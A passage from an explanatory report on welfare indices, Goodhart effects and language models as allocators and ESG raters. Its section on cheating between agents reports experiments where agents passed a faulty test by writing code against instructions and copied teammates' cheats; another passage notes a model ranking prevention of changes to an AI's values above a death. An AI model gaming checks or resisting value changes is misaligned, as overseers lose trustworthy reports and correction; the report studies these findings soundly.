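| Options searched | Best real value available | Real value of winner, normal errors | Real value of winner, rare huge mistakes |
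|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

With up to 1,000 options, the index with rare mistakes is clearly better. At 100,000, the agent is almost certain to find a mistake, and its choice is no better than a random one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an index's error is independent of real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected real value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and real value has no upper limit, the expected real value keeps rising without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) adds that the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.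 If real value has the heavier tail, a very high score is good evidence of a very good option.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure further is useless and strong when it is harmful. They simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever they see, and tested 100,000 versions of it using a measure that underestimated this attachment. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

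Errors can also depend on real value, for instance when the developers of the weakest projects exaggerate the most. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the real share of a very high score as

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of real value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive share. If the error varies more than real value, the same expression can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so a higher score is a sign of a worse project.

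Nobody seems to have measured how often social indices are wrong by extreme amounts, but ratios such as SROI tend to include a few enormous overestimates, because an analyst multiplies estimates of deadweight, attribution and duration, and their errors multiply too. Real differences between programmes may also be very large, in which case they partly explain the top ratios. If the errors and the real differences both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and vary equally, a programme whose ratio is 16 times the median is typically about four times as good as the median programme.

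### What happens to reward models

Developers of language models have run into over-optimisation since they began training on learned reward models. To study it, researchers usually let a large reward model stand in for the true goal, train a smaller one to imitate it, and optimise a language model against the smaller one. In 2022 Gao and colleagues found that as the language model moves away from its starting point, the true reward at first rises with the square root of the distance, then levels off or falls (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's outputs have changed.

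Aouad and colleagues worked out how the gain also depends on the amount of human feedback. In simplified form, the most that anyone can achieve is

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K the distance moved, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When they trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They liken the process to picking from a list of normally distributed options with the help of noisy comparisons.

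Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million would raise it by only about 8%. Moving the model further than the data support does not raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges and a large model trained on Reddit votes as the reference. One mid-sized judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, agreed with the reference on 83% of story pairs after training, compared with 60% before. The story-writing model that learned from the trained judge reached a reference rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The one that learned from the untrained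 judge finished at 542.

Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed tests than judges that answered immediately, but writers trained with the reasoning judges turned out worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. A writer in training keeps producing new kinds of story that the fixed tests don't include, and its judge misjudges some of them. The writers' decline may partly reflect flaws in the reference model used to score them, which matched Reddit votes only 79% of the time, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The result is still a reason for caution about choosing a welfare index because it agrees well with past assessments.

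*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, gives the same explanation for over-optimisation in general. Training pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light-tailed errors, which is somewhat reassuring because very large errors are then rare. But they doubt that the errors are independent of real quality, and they expect some future rewards to have heavy tails. With heavy tails, a common safeguard, a penalty on how far a model moves from its original behaviour, would fail, because the model could get an enormous reward from a few extreme outputs while hardly changing overall.

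### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculations above treat each agent as searching alone, but agents that share their work can also share the errors they find. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

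With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of this difference to one line in the teams' instructions, under which any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

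Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat still shows them how. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, where no work was labelled, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

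It is less clear whether the habit of cheating carries over to other tasks. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

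The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. An agent that distributes money by a welfare index may have no rule against exploiting the index's errors, and may not be able to tell whether a high score reflects an error or a good programme. If many such agents share their results and one happens to overestimate a programme, they can all put their budgets into it.

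### When mild optimisation helps

None of this means that an operator should ignore an imperfect index. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a text generator that produces three possible answers:

| Answer | How often | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

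The third answer is rare and the worst, but it has the highest reward because it triggers a flaw in the reward. A random answer has an expected acceptability of 0.74. If the system generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, this rises to 0.84, because the choice is usually between the first two, which the reward ranks correctly. With 100 answers it falls to 0.47, because the third answer is almost certainly among them and is then selected.

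Mild optimisation helps when the index ranks the options the agent is likely to meet in roughly the right order. Strong optimisation also helps if the index's errors are independent and light-tailed. For an index with missing attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the objective raise true welfare if the index covers the attributes that currently yield the most welfare for the resources they use and the agent does not waste resources. The recommender in their example raised welfare while revenue and engagement were the neglected attributes. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, because which attributes matter most changes as the agent improves some and runs down others.

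Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about much more capable systems. They consider a fixed objective that judges an agent only by outcomes, as a welfare index does. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the same model, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its abilities does a lot of good. The argument assumes that the vast majority of possible outcomes are far worse than the present. This is plausible for an agent that could change much of the world but hardly applies to one that chooses between three grant applications.

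In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and that strong optimisation is probably harmful by default. The first claim is convincing for social indices, because a funder may wait years for a good evaluation, whereas Raychev and colleagues had a reference to check against and could watch their writer's rating fall. The second claim is less certain, since optimisation never reaches such a point when errors are normally distributed, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

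An operator can at least control how many options the agent searches. When a foundation uses an index to rank ten applications, the top row of the table of rare mistakes applies, and the index works almost perfectly. The bottom row applies if the foundation lets an agent draft 100,000 variants of a proposal and fund the one that scores highest on the same index.

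## How AI systems behave when asked to allocate for social benefit

Limiting the number of options an agent searches doesn't determine who gets what. If an operator tells an allocator, an AI system that distributes a limited resource, only to be fair, the outcome depends on weights the operator never chose. Researchers have begun to measure those weights by giving language models resources to distribute.

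### Twenty models hand out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a language model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns jobs to 12 residents. The residents are smaller language models of very different abilities, and the jobs are mathematics problems and research questions. A resident earns a commission for every job, whether or not the answer is right, so the researchers measure each resident's welfare by the number of jobs it receives. If a resident fails, the mayor can give the job to someone else. Each of the 63 cases contains 50 jobs that the same residents tend to do well, so that giving everyone a turn always reduces efficiency.

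Fairness in the benchmark is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

G = ΣⱼΣₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xⱼ is the number of jobs resident j has received, n is the number of residents and x̄ is the average number of jobs per resident. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of residents and rescales the total. G is 0 if everyone has the same number of jobs and approaches 1 if one resident out of many has them all. If k of the 12 residents share the work equally and the rest get none, fairness is k/12.

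Efficiency is return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of all the answers. The final score is

SWF = (1 − G) × ROI

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and four simple rules. These are some of the results:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: residents with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
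| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: any of the six best returns so far | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Random choice scores higher than 15 of the 20 models. The fewest-jobs rule and the rule that considers only returns both score higher than all 20.

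Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. The models did concentrate the work, and every one distributed it less equally than random choice. GPT-5-High's fairness was about what you'd get if five residents shared all the jobs equally. But the models gained surprisingly little efficiency by doing so. The highest return for any model was 69, compared with 122 for the returns rule. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-jobs rule on both fairness and efficiency, so no weighting of the two could justify its allocation.

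This is likely because the mayor's instructions included each resident's results on general ability tests. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with those results but only 0.26 with the returns residents had produced. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.80. Several models that do well on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, relied heavily on the test results. GPT-5-High ranked second on Arena but last here, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 ranked 25th on Arena but first here. Large models tend to do well on tests but are expensive to run, so good test results are a poor guide to return on cost.

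The developers of all 20 models have since released newer ones. The conference version of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still covers 20 models. Nobody seems to have published results for current models, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to use today.

### Shorter answers and threats of dismissal

Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a resident. With a limit of one short sentence, fairness fell for at least seven of the nine models, but GPT-5-High became slightly fairer. Efficiency rose for five models and fell for four. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS got worse on both, with fairness down from 0.45 to 0.26 and efficiency from 69 to 47. These results only partly support the paper's finding that shorter reasoning consistently made allocations less equal and more efficient, which is not mentioned in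 the abstract of the 2026 version.

The models were also sensitive to pressure. The researchers added a sentence or two to the instructions of ten models and compared the results with the original runs.

| Addition to the instructions | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Being unfair risks dismissal | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Being fair strengthens the mayor's position | +0.08 | −7.3 |
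| Fairness is a principle of justice | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Fairness is part of the team's culture | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat of dismissal, which raised its fairness from 0.48 to 0.70 and cut its efficiency from 72 to 53. Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both open with the order "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while the two moral appeals contain no order, so the models may have been following the instruction. A better test would also include that order without a threat or promise.

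### The same results under another formula

The benchmark's score is itself a composite index, and the models were not given its formula. Their instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and after each round they received the current Gini coefficient and return. Neither the instructions nor this feedback included the fact that a 1% loss of fairness would cancel out a 1% gain in efficiency. A low score can therefore mean that a model allocated badly, or that it made a different trade-off from the one in the formula.

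In a product, exponents act as weights. When fairness is squared, a 1% loss of fairness cancels out an efficiency gain of about 2%. The table applies this to the published averages and gives each model's rank among the 20 in brackets.

| Allocator | Published score | Fairness × efficiency | Fairness² × efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.1 (1) | 32.0 (2) | 19.0 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.0 (2) | 31.5 (3) | 16.7 (3) |
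| Kimi-K2 | 28.5 (3) | 30.3 (5) | 19.3 (1) |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 28.1 (4) | 31.0 (4) | 13.8 (9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.0 (5) | 33.8 (1) | 16.6 (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.6 (6) | 29.8 (6) | 14.4 (6) |
| Qwen3-Max | 24.6 (12) | 28.1 (8) | 16.1 (5) |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| Fewest-jobs rule | 36.5 | 37.3 | 35.8 |
| Best-returns rule | 31.2 | 30.5 | 7.6 |

Squaring fairness in the score puts Kimi-K2 first and drops Hunyuan-TurboS to ninth. Random choice then scores higher than every model, and the best-returns rule, which had outscored them all, drops to the level of the worst model.

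The second and third columns should be identical, because the score is defined as fairness times efficiency, yet different models rank first in them. The order of calculation probably explains the difference. Shi and colleagues don't say how they averaged over the 63 cases, but they may have calculated a score for each case and then averaged the scores. Suppose a model has a fairness of 0.8 and an efficiency of 40 in one case, and 0.2 and 100 in another. Multiplying its average fairness of 0.5 by its average efficiency of 70 gives 35, but its scores in the two cases are 32 and 20, which average 26. Averaging the scores this way lowers the result for a model that is fair in some cases and efficient in others. It would explain why 19 of the 20 published scores are lower than the product of the averages, and Claude Sonnet 4 loses the most from it.

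Claude Sonnet 4 also has two baseline scores in the paper. Its leaderboard score of 27.98 puts it fifth, but the score of 30.22 in an appendix would put it first. Differences of two or three points between models are therefore too small to rely on.

The five models at the top of the leaderboard are the only ones that no other model beats on both average fairness and average efficiency. One of the five will therefore rank first among the models on any index that combines those two averages and rewards both, whatever weights it gives them. However, none of the five scores as high as the fewest-jobs rule unless the index gives efficiency more weight than the published formula does.

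### What models do when told to be fair

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) looked for the same tilt towards efficiency by asking three older models to divide a set of objects "fairly" among people who valued them differently. They measured total welfare, the sum of the value each person placed on what they received, as a share of the highest possible total. They also measured a kind of envy, using a test that an allocation passes if nobody would prefer another person's bundle after one item is removed from it. A score of 35% means that the worst-placed person has 35% of the value needed to pass.

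| Allocator | Total welfare | Freedom from envy, up to one item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of people's values | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm's allocations pass the envy test every time, and their total welfare is only six to eight points lower than the models'. So when an operator asked these models for fairness, they mostly produced allocations with high total welfare instead.

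Explaining the envy test in the prompt helped a little. Dropping all mention of fairness and goods and stating the test as a bare mathematical problem worked best. GPT-4o and Gemini then stayed close to the test even where it conflicted with total welfare, although Claude's choices still favoured the total. Cookson and colleagues think the word "fair" leads a model to mix the stated criterion with its existing notions of fairness.

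Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in dictator games, a simpler setting in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Most models split it equally, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than people usually show in experiments. The two findings can be reconciled, because splitting a fixed sum equally leaves the total unchanged. In the mayor's town and in Cookson and colleagues' problems, equality lowers the total, and the models often gave up equality. But Cook and colleagues also found that they could shift the models' choices by changing the prompt, for instance by hiding the social context, so it isn't safe to assume that the models have a general dislike of inequality.

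Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to find each model's exact position between the two extremes. They assumed that a model judges a disaster-relief plan by averaging different groups' losses, using the same family of averages as the old and new HDI. Here the family's parameter, p, runs from 1, where only the average loss matters (the utilitarian view), to infinity, where only the largest loss matters. The researchers repeatedly asked each model to choose between two plans and used each answer to narrow the range of possible values of p. This took ten questions or fewer on average.

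The models' apparent position depended on where the search began. All four came out as roughly utilitarian when it started from p = 1, but they tended to come out as more egalitarian when it started from infinity with the same scenario. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were matching their answers to the position the first questions seemed to imply. Whatever the cause, a funder who used this method to audit an allocator could get either result by choosing the starting point.

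The most recent of these experiments makes the model a recipient. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and asked whether its own share was acceptable. They had already asked 150 people the same questions. The models' answers matched the people's in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched in 61% of cases, less often than Phi-4, a small open model.

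The models were more likely than people to accept a share that left them nothing to envy, and less likely to accept one that met only a weaker standard. They also almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but leave them worse off, although some people did. The form of the question mattered again. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models that could see every pirate's share, and found that an offer to swap led the models to compare payoffs, while a question about acceptability led them to check whether they had a quarter of the total value or anything to envy. These results provide little direct evidence about allocators, because someone who insists on a fair share may still divide things unfairly among others.

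### Exchange rates between lives

An agent that distributes aid between countries needs some rate of exchange between a life saved in one country and a life saved in another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and co-authors tried to work out the rates that language models use when nobody gives them one. According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes. They then fitted a utility μ to each outcome so that

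P(model chooses A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each σ measures how much the choices vary. Larger models gave more consistent answers. For lives, the team fitted a curve to each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved, and looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility. By this calculation GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life.

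Because of the logarithm, a modest difference in the utility a model assigns to equal numbers of people in two countries can produce a large exchange rate. If the countries have the same a, the rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a at 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10, and half that difference gives 3.2.

Critics have also objected to the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint lets a model value two countries' lives equally, with a four-point scale that has no midpoint. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, and the paper argues that the original result should be interpreted with this in mind. A model that values two lives equally cannot express this in a forced choice, so a slight habit, such as preferring a particular word, can determine the answer. When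 other critics reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Mazeika has said that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to one.

Real budgets force choices too, so forced choice can't be the full explanation. An agent with enough money for one clinic must put it in one country. But it would usually know the costs and needs in each place and could reason about them, so a quick answer to a question that gives only nationality is weak evidence of what it would do.

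Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the rates at which models trade one outcome for another stay the same across settings. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes in five settings: with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before answering. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but their relative utilities did. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between settings.

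These are ratios of utilities rather than numbers of lives, so they aren't directly comparable with the tenfold rate for GPT-4o. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, though the median is less affected. Some of the changes in order are hard to explain this way. In the school-essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three settings.

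Even within one setting, a model's answers may not fit a single set of weights. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts of money. If someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, they should be willing to exchange the first for the second plus £10. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. By contrast, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the paired choices with seven newer models and could predict 94% of the choices they had held back. Models can apparently be consistent within one type of question and inconsistent across types, so weights inferred from a model's paired choices may not hold when it has to name an amount.

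Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferences affect behaviour. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so they evidently could write better, but the prospect of saving the lives they ranked highest didn't lead them to do so.

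This is reassuring about whether models secretly work harder for some causes, but less so about allocation, where the behaviour at issue is the choice of cause rather than the effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and co-authors that found models' donation advice did follow their measured preferences. A charity's request for advice on where to send its money is closer to that experiment than to an essay competition.

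### Systems trained on a stated welfare goal

Some researchers avoid hidden weights by training a system on an explicit welfare goal. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020. In their simulated economy, workers gather materials, build houses and trade, while a planner sets tax rates. The workers and the planner all learn by trial and error. The researchers defined the planner's goal as equality multiplied by productivity, the same form as the benchmark score of Shi and colleagues. The learned taxes did 16% better on this measure than the alternatives, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

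In a test with human players, the learned tax policy did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better on a second measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. A government could therefore judge the policy equal to Saez's formula or better than it, depending on which index it had adopted.

Democratic AI, which Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, used votes instead of a fixed welfare formula. People with unequal starting sums played an investment game in which they could keep their money or put it into a shared fund, and a rule trained to win the players' votes divided the proceeds. The rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority against rules that humans had designed. The players' votes determined how much weight equality received, but the researchers had chosen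 majority vote as the measure of success.

Newer systems mostly go back to formulas written by their designers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a language model on a "social welfare" reward, although the society consists of one user and the model:

W = √(U × L)

Zhu and colleagues calculate social welfare from the user's welfare and the model's, and they fixed the weights within each before training. The user's welfare is 50% answer quality, 30% speed of reasoning and 20% brevity. The model's is 40% answer quality, 20% brevity and 40% use of their prescribed reasoning format. They report a 7.2% gain in social welfare over other methods on familiar types of task, but the gain doesn't measure benefit alone, because it includes the reward for using their format. Users' satisfaction ratings did rise by 11.3%.

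Before it answers, the model has to estimate how much each possible reply would benefit each side. In training it sometimes gave both sides the same payoff for every reply, which made the problem trivial, so the researchers had to add a rule against it. They could change the model's behaviour without retraining by editing the payoffs. In one example, lowering the user's payoff for each word of output made the model answer directly instead of asking a clarifying question.

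Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for written rules that make a group of agents do well together. Six language-model agents gather resources on a small grid, and every ten turns the simulation removes the one that has contributed least. The researchers rated each set of rules by

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where P is productivity, V the share of agents that survive and C the amount of conflict, with negative totals counted as zero. A language model proposed changes to the rules, and the search kept those that scored well.

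| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5, which knew the goal | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Kumar and colleagues chose the weights, but the winner here doesn't depend on them, because the evolved rules are at least as good as the others on every component. The weights do affect second place, where the helpful, harmless and honest rules would overtake Claude's if conflict had more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity. The weight on survival hardly matters, because the simulation always removes four of the six agents, leaving at most a third alive.

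The evolved rules also cut communication from 62% of the agents' actions to 0.9%, because talking used up turns without raising the index. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof similarly reduces every attribute omitted from its objective.

### From simulations to real budgets

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of a language-model agent that makes the final decisions on grants, aid or public services. The real systems that researchers have described are narrower. The website Spliddit let people divide shared goods by entering how much they valued each item, and used the same product-maximising algorithm that Cookson and colleagues compared with language models. Its designers chose the objective, and the algorithm applied it to the values users entered.

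During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning to help decide who would receive emergency cash. The system estimated poverty from mobile phone records to direct money to the poorest people in areas the government and charity had selected. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in 2022 that it missed 4% to 21% fewer of the people it was meant to reach than the geographic alternatives the government had considered. Officials and the charity set the goal, and the system estimated who was poor. An agent told to reduce poverty with a given budget would have to make many of the decisions that people made in Togo.

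The tilt towards efficiency is the laboratory finding least likely to hold unchanged in real programmes. Shi and colleagues built their cases so that fairness and efficiency would always conflict, and Cookson and colleagues designed their artificial problems to sharpen that conflict. When Cookson and colleagues used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, the models came closer to passing the envy test than they had in comparable artificial ones. Real programmes may offer more chances to be fair without losing much efficiency. However, the mayor in the simulation learned at once whether a resident had done the job, which an aid agency rarely does. If models rely on impressive profiles even when they can see results, they may rely on those profiles more when no results are available.

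Sensitivity to wording is much more likely to carry over. It appears in older and newer models, in tasks as different as assigning jobs and comparing lives, and under several measurement methods. An aid agency that tests a model with a neutral questionnaire and then has it choose projects while drafting a press release may get different priorities from the ones it approved. The agency should test the model with the full instructions and the actual task, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

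## When AI systems do the measuring

An agent that distributes money needs scores, and AI systems increasingly produce those too. This might reduce the disagreement between ESG ratings, since more of that disagreement comes from measurement than from scope or weights. One language model can read every company's report with the same instructions, for much less than a team of analysts would cost. But raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, and AI raters are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

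Some disagreement is also worth keeping. *The Market for ESG Ratings* argues that two agencies disagree most when they specialise in different categories, which is when investors learn most from having both. AI raters would help most with plain facts, such as who chairs the board.

### From a company report to a score

In *ESGLens*, Yang and Chen (2026) describe a prototype that predicts a company's ESG score from its report. The program splits the report into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each disclosure standard, such as total energy use, it retrieves the 20 most relevant passages, and ChatGPT summarises them. The program then converts the summary into an embedding, which a small neural network uses to predict the score. Yang and Chen trained the network on scores from the ratings agency LSEG (formerly Refinitiv).

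On about 300 reports for 2022, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with LSEG's scores. The prototype used only five environmental standards, while LSEG also scores social and governance matters, so a modest correlation was likely. But when Yang and Chen replaced ChatGPT's embeddings with those of two older models, the correlation on the same reports fell to 0.16 and 0.17.

Better software would bring the predictions closer to LSEG's scores, but not necessarily to the truth. Perfect predictions would differ from the other agencies' scores as much as LSEG's do. They would also reflect LSEG's rule of treating a missing answer to a yes-or-no question as "no".

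The system can also misread the report. In one test on energy use, it extracted ten items. Yang and Chen count eight as correct, but they describe faults in four. One was a plan rather than something the company had done, one was about water, not energy, and two were near copies of the examples in the instructions. Other systems extract data more reliably, and Yang and Chen cite one with an average accuracy of up to 95% on standard tables.

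Instead of copying an agency, a developer can give a model the scoring rules and ask it to apply them. *The AI Annotator* (2025) tested this on the sustainability reports of European football clubs, using human experts' scores as the standard. GPT-4o was about 56% accurate and Qwen-2 34%. GPT-4o also invented information or broke the scoring instructions in 16% of cases. Having it check its own answers cut this to 10%, but accuracy rose only to 58%. Qwen-2 and Llama 3 were least accurate when they were most confident, so keeping only their confident scores would have lowered accuracy. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

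News can also be a source of scores. In *Large Language Models as ESG Sentiment Generators*, a master's thesis from 2025–26, Martino asked five newer models for a daily ESG sentiment score for each of eight European countries throughout 2024. The resulting 14,640 scores varied substantially between models, in how much they moved and in which countries' scores moved together. They had little connection with stock returns once Martino took the wider market into account. This doesn't show which model was right, because stock returns are a poor test of how well a country treats its workers or protects its rivers.

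Satellites and sensors let a rater score a company without relying on the company's own account. A program estimates a physical quantity, such as the area of forest cleared around a mine, and a formula converts it into a score. The company's wording no longer affects the result, but the rater still has to decide what counts as forest and how much of the clearing the mine caused.

Comparisons between AI raters and traditional agencies are also hard to interpret, because the agencies may use AI themselves. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence for ESG Assessments* describes using machine learning and language models at every stage, from gathering data to producing insights for investors. An AI rater may agree closely with such an agency because both use similar software.

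Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, propose that language models and human experts build benchmark datasets together, which anyone could use to test a rating agency's methods. They keep experts involved partly because models typically answer only 55% to 70% of ESG questions correctly. They would score each dataset's trustworthiness with a weighted combination of credibility, reliability, "human–AI intimacy" and self-serving purpose. This score is another composite index, so someone would have to choose its weights too. The benchmark would also draw on companies with exemplary reporting, which makes it a weak test of how well an agency detects bad ones.

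### Reward models that disagree

Reward models are AI training's nearest equivalent to rating agencies, because developers use them to score a language model's answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten open reward models that ranked among the top 31 on RewardBench, a test of how well such models predict people's preferences. They had each model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

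The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. One model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It scored "pathologist" at −9.25, about as low as "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues also found that models gave lower scores to references to groups such as Jews and Black people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful answers. A reward model with this flaw could give a grant proposal a lower score because it names the people it would help.

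Rating agencies disagree partly because they have different purposes, whereas these reward models are all trained to predict what people prefer. The reasons reward models disagree are also harder to find, because agencies score companies by category, while a typical reward model produces only an overall score.

One-word answers are unusual, so the models may agree more about ordinary answers. This is only partly reassuring, because training against a reward model tends to push a language model towards unusual outputs.

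### Strict judges, lenient judges and the halo effect

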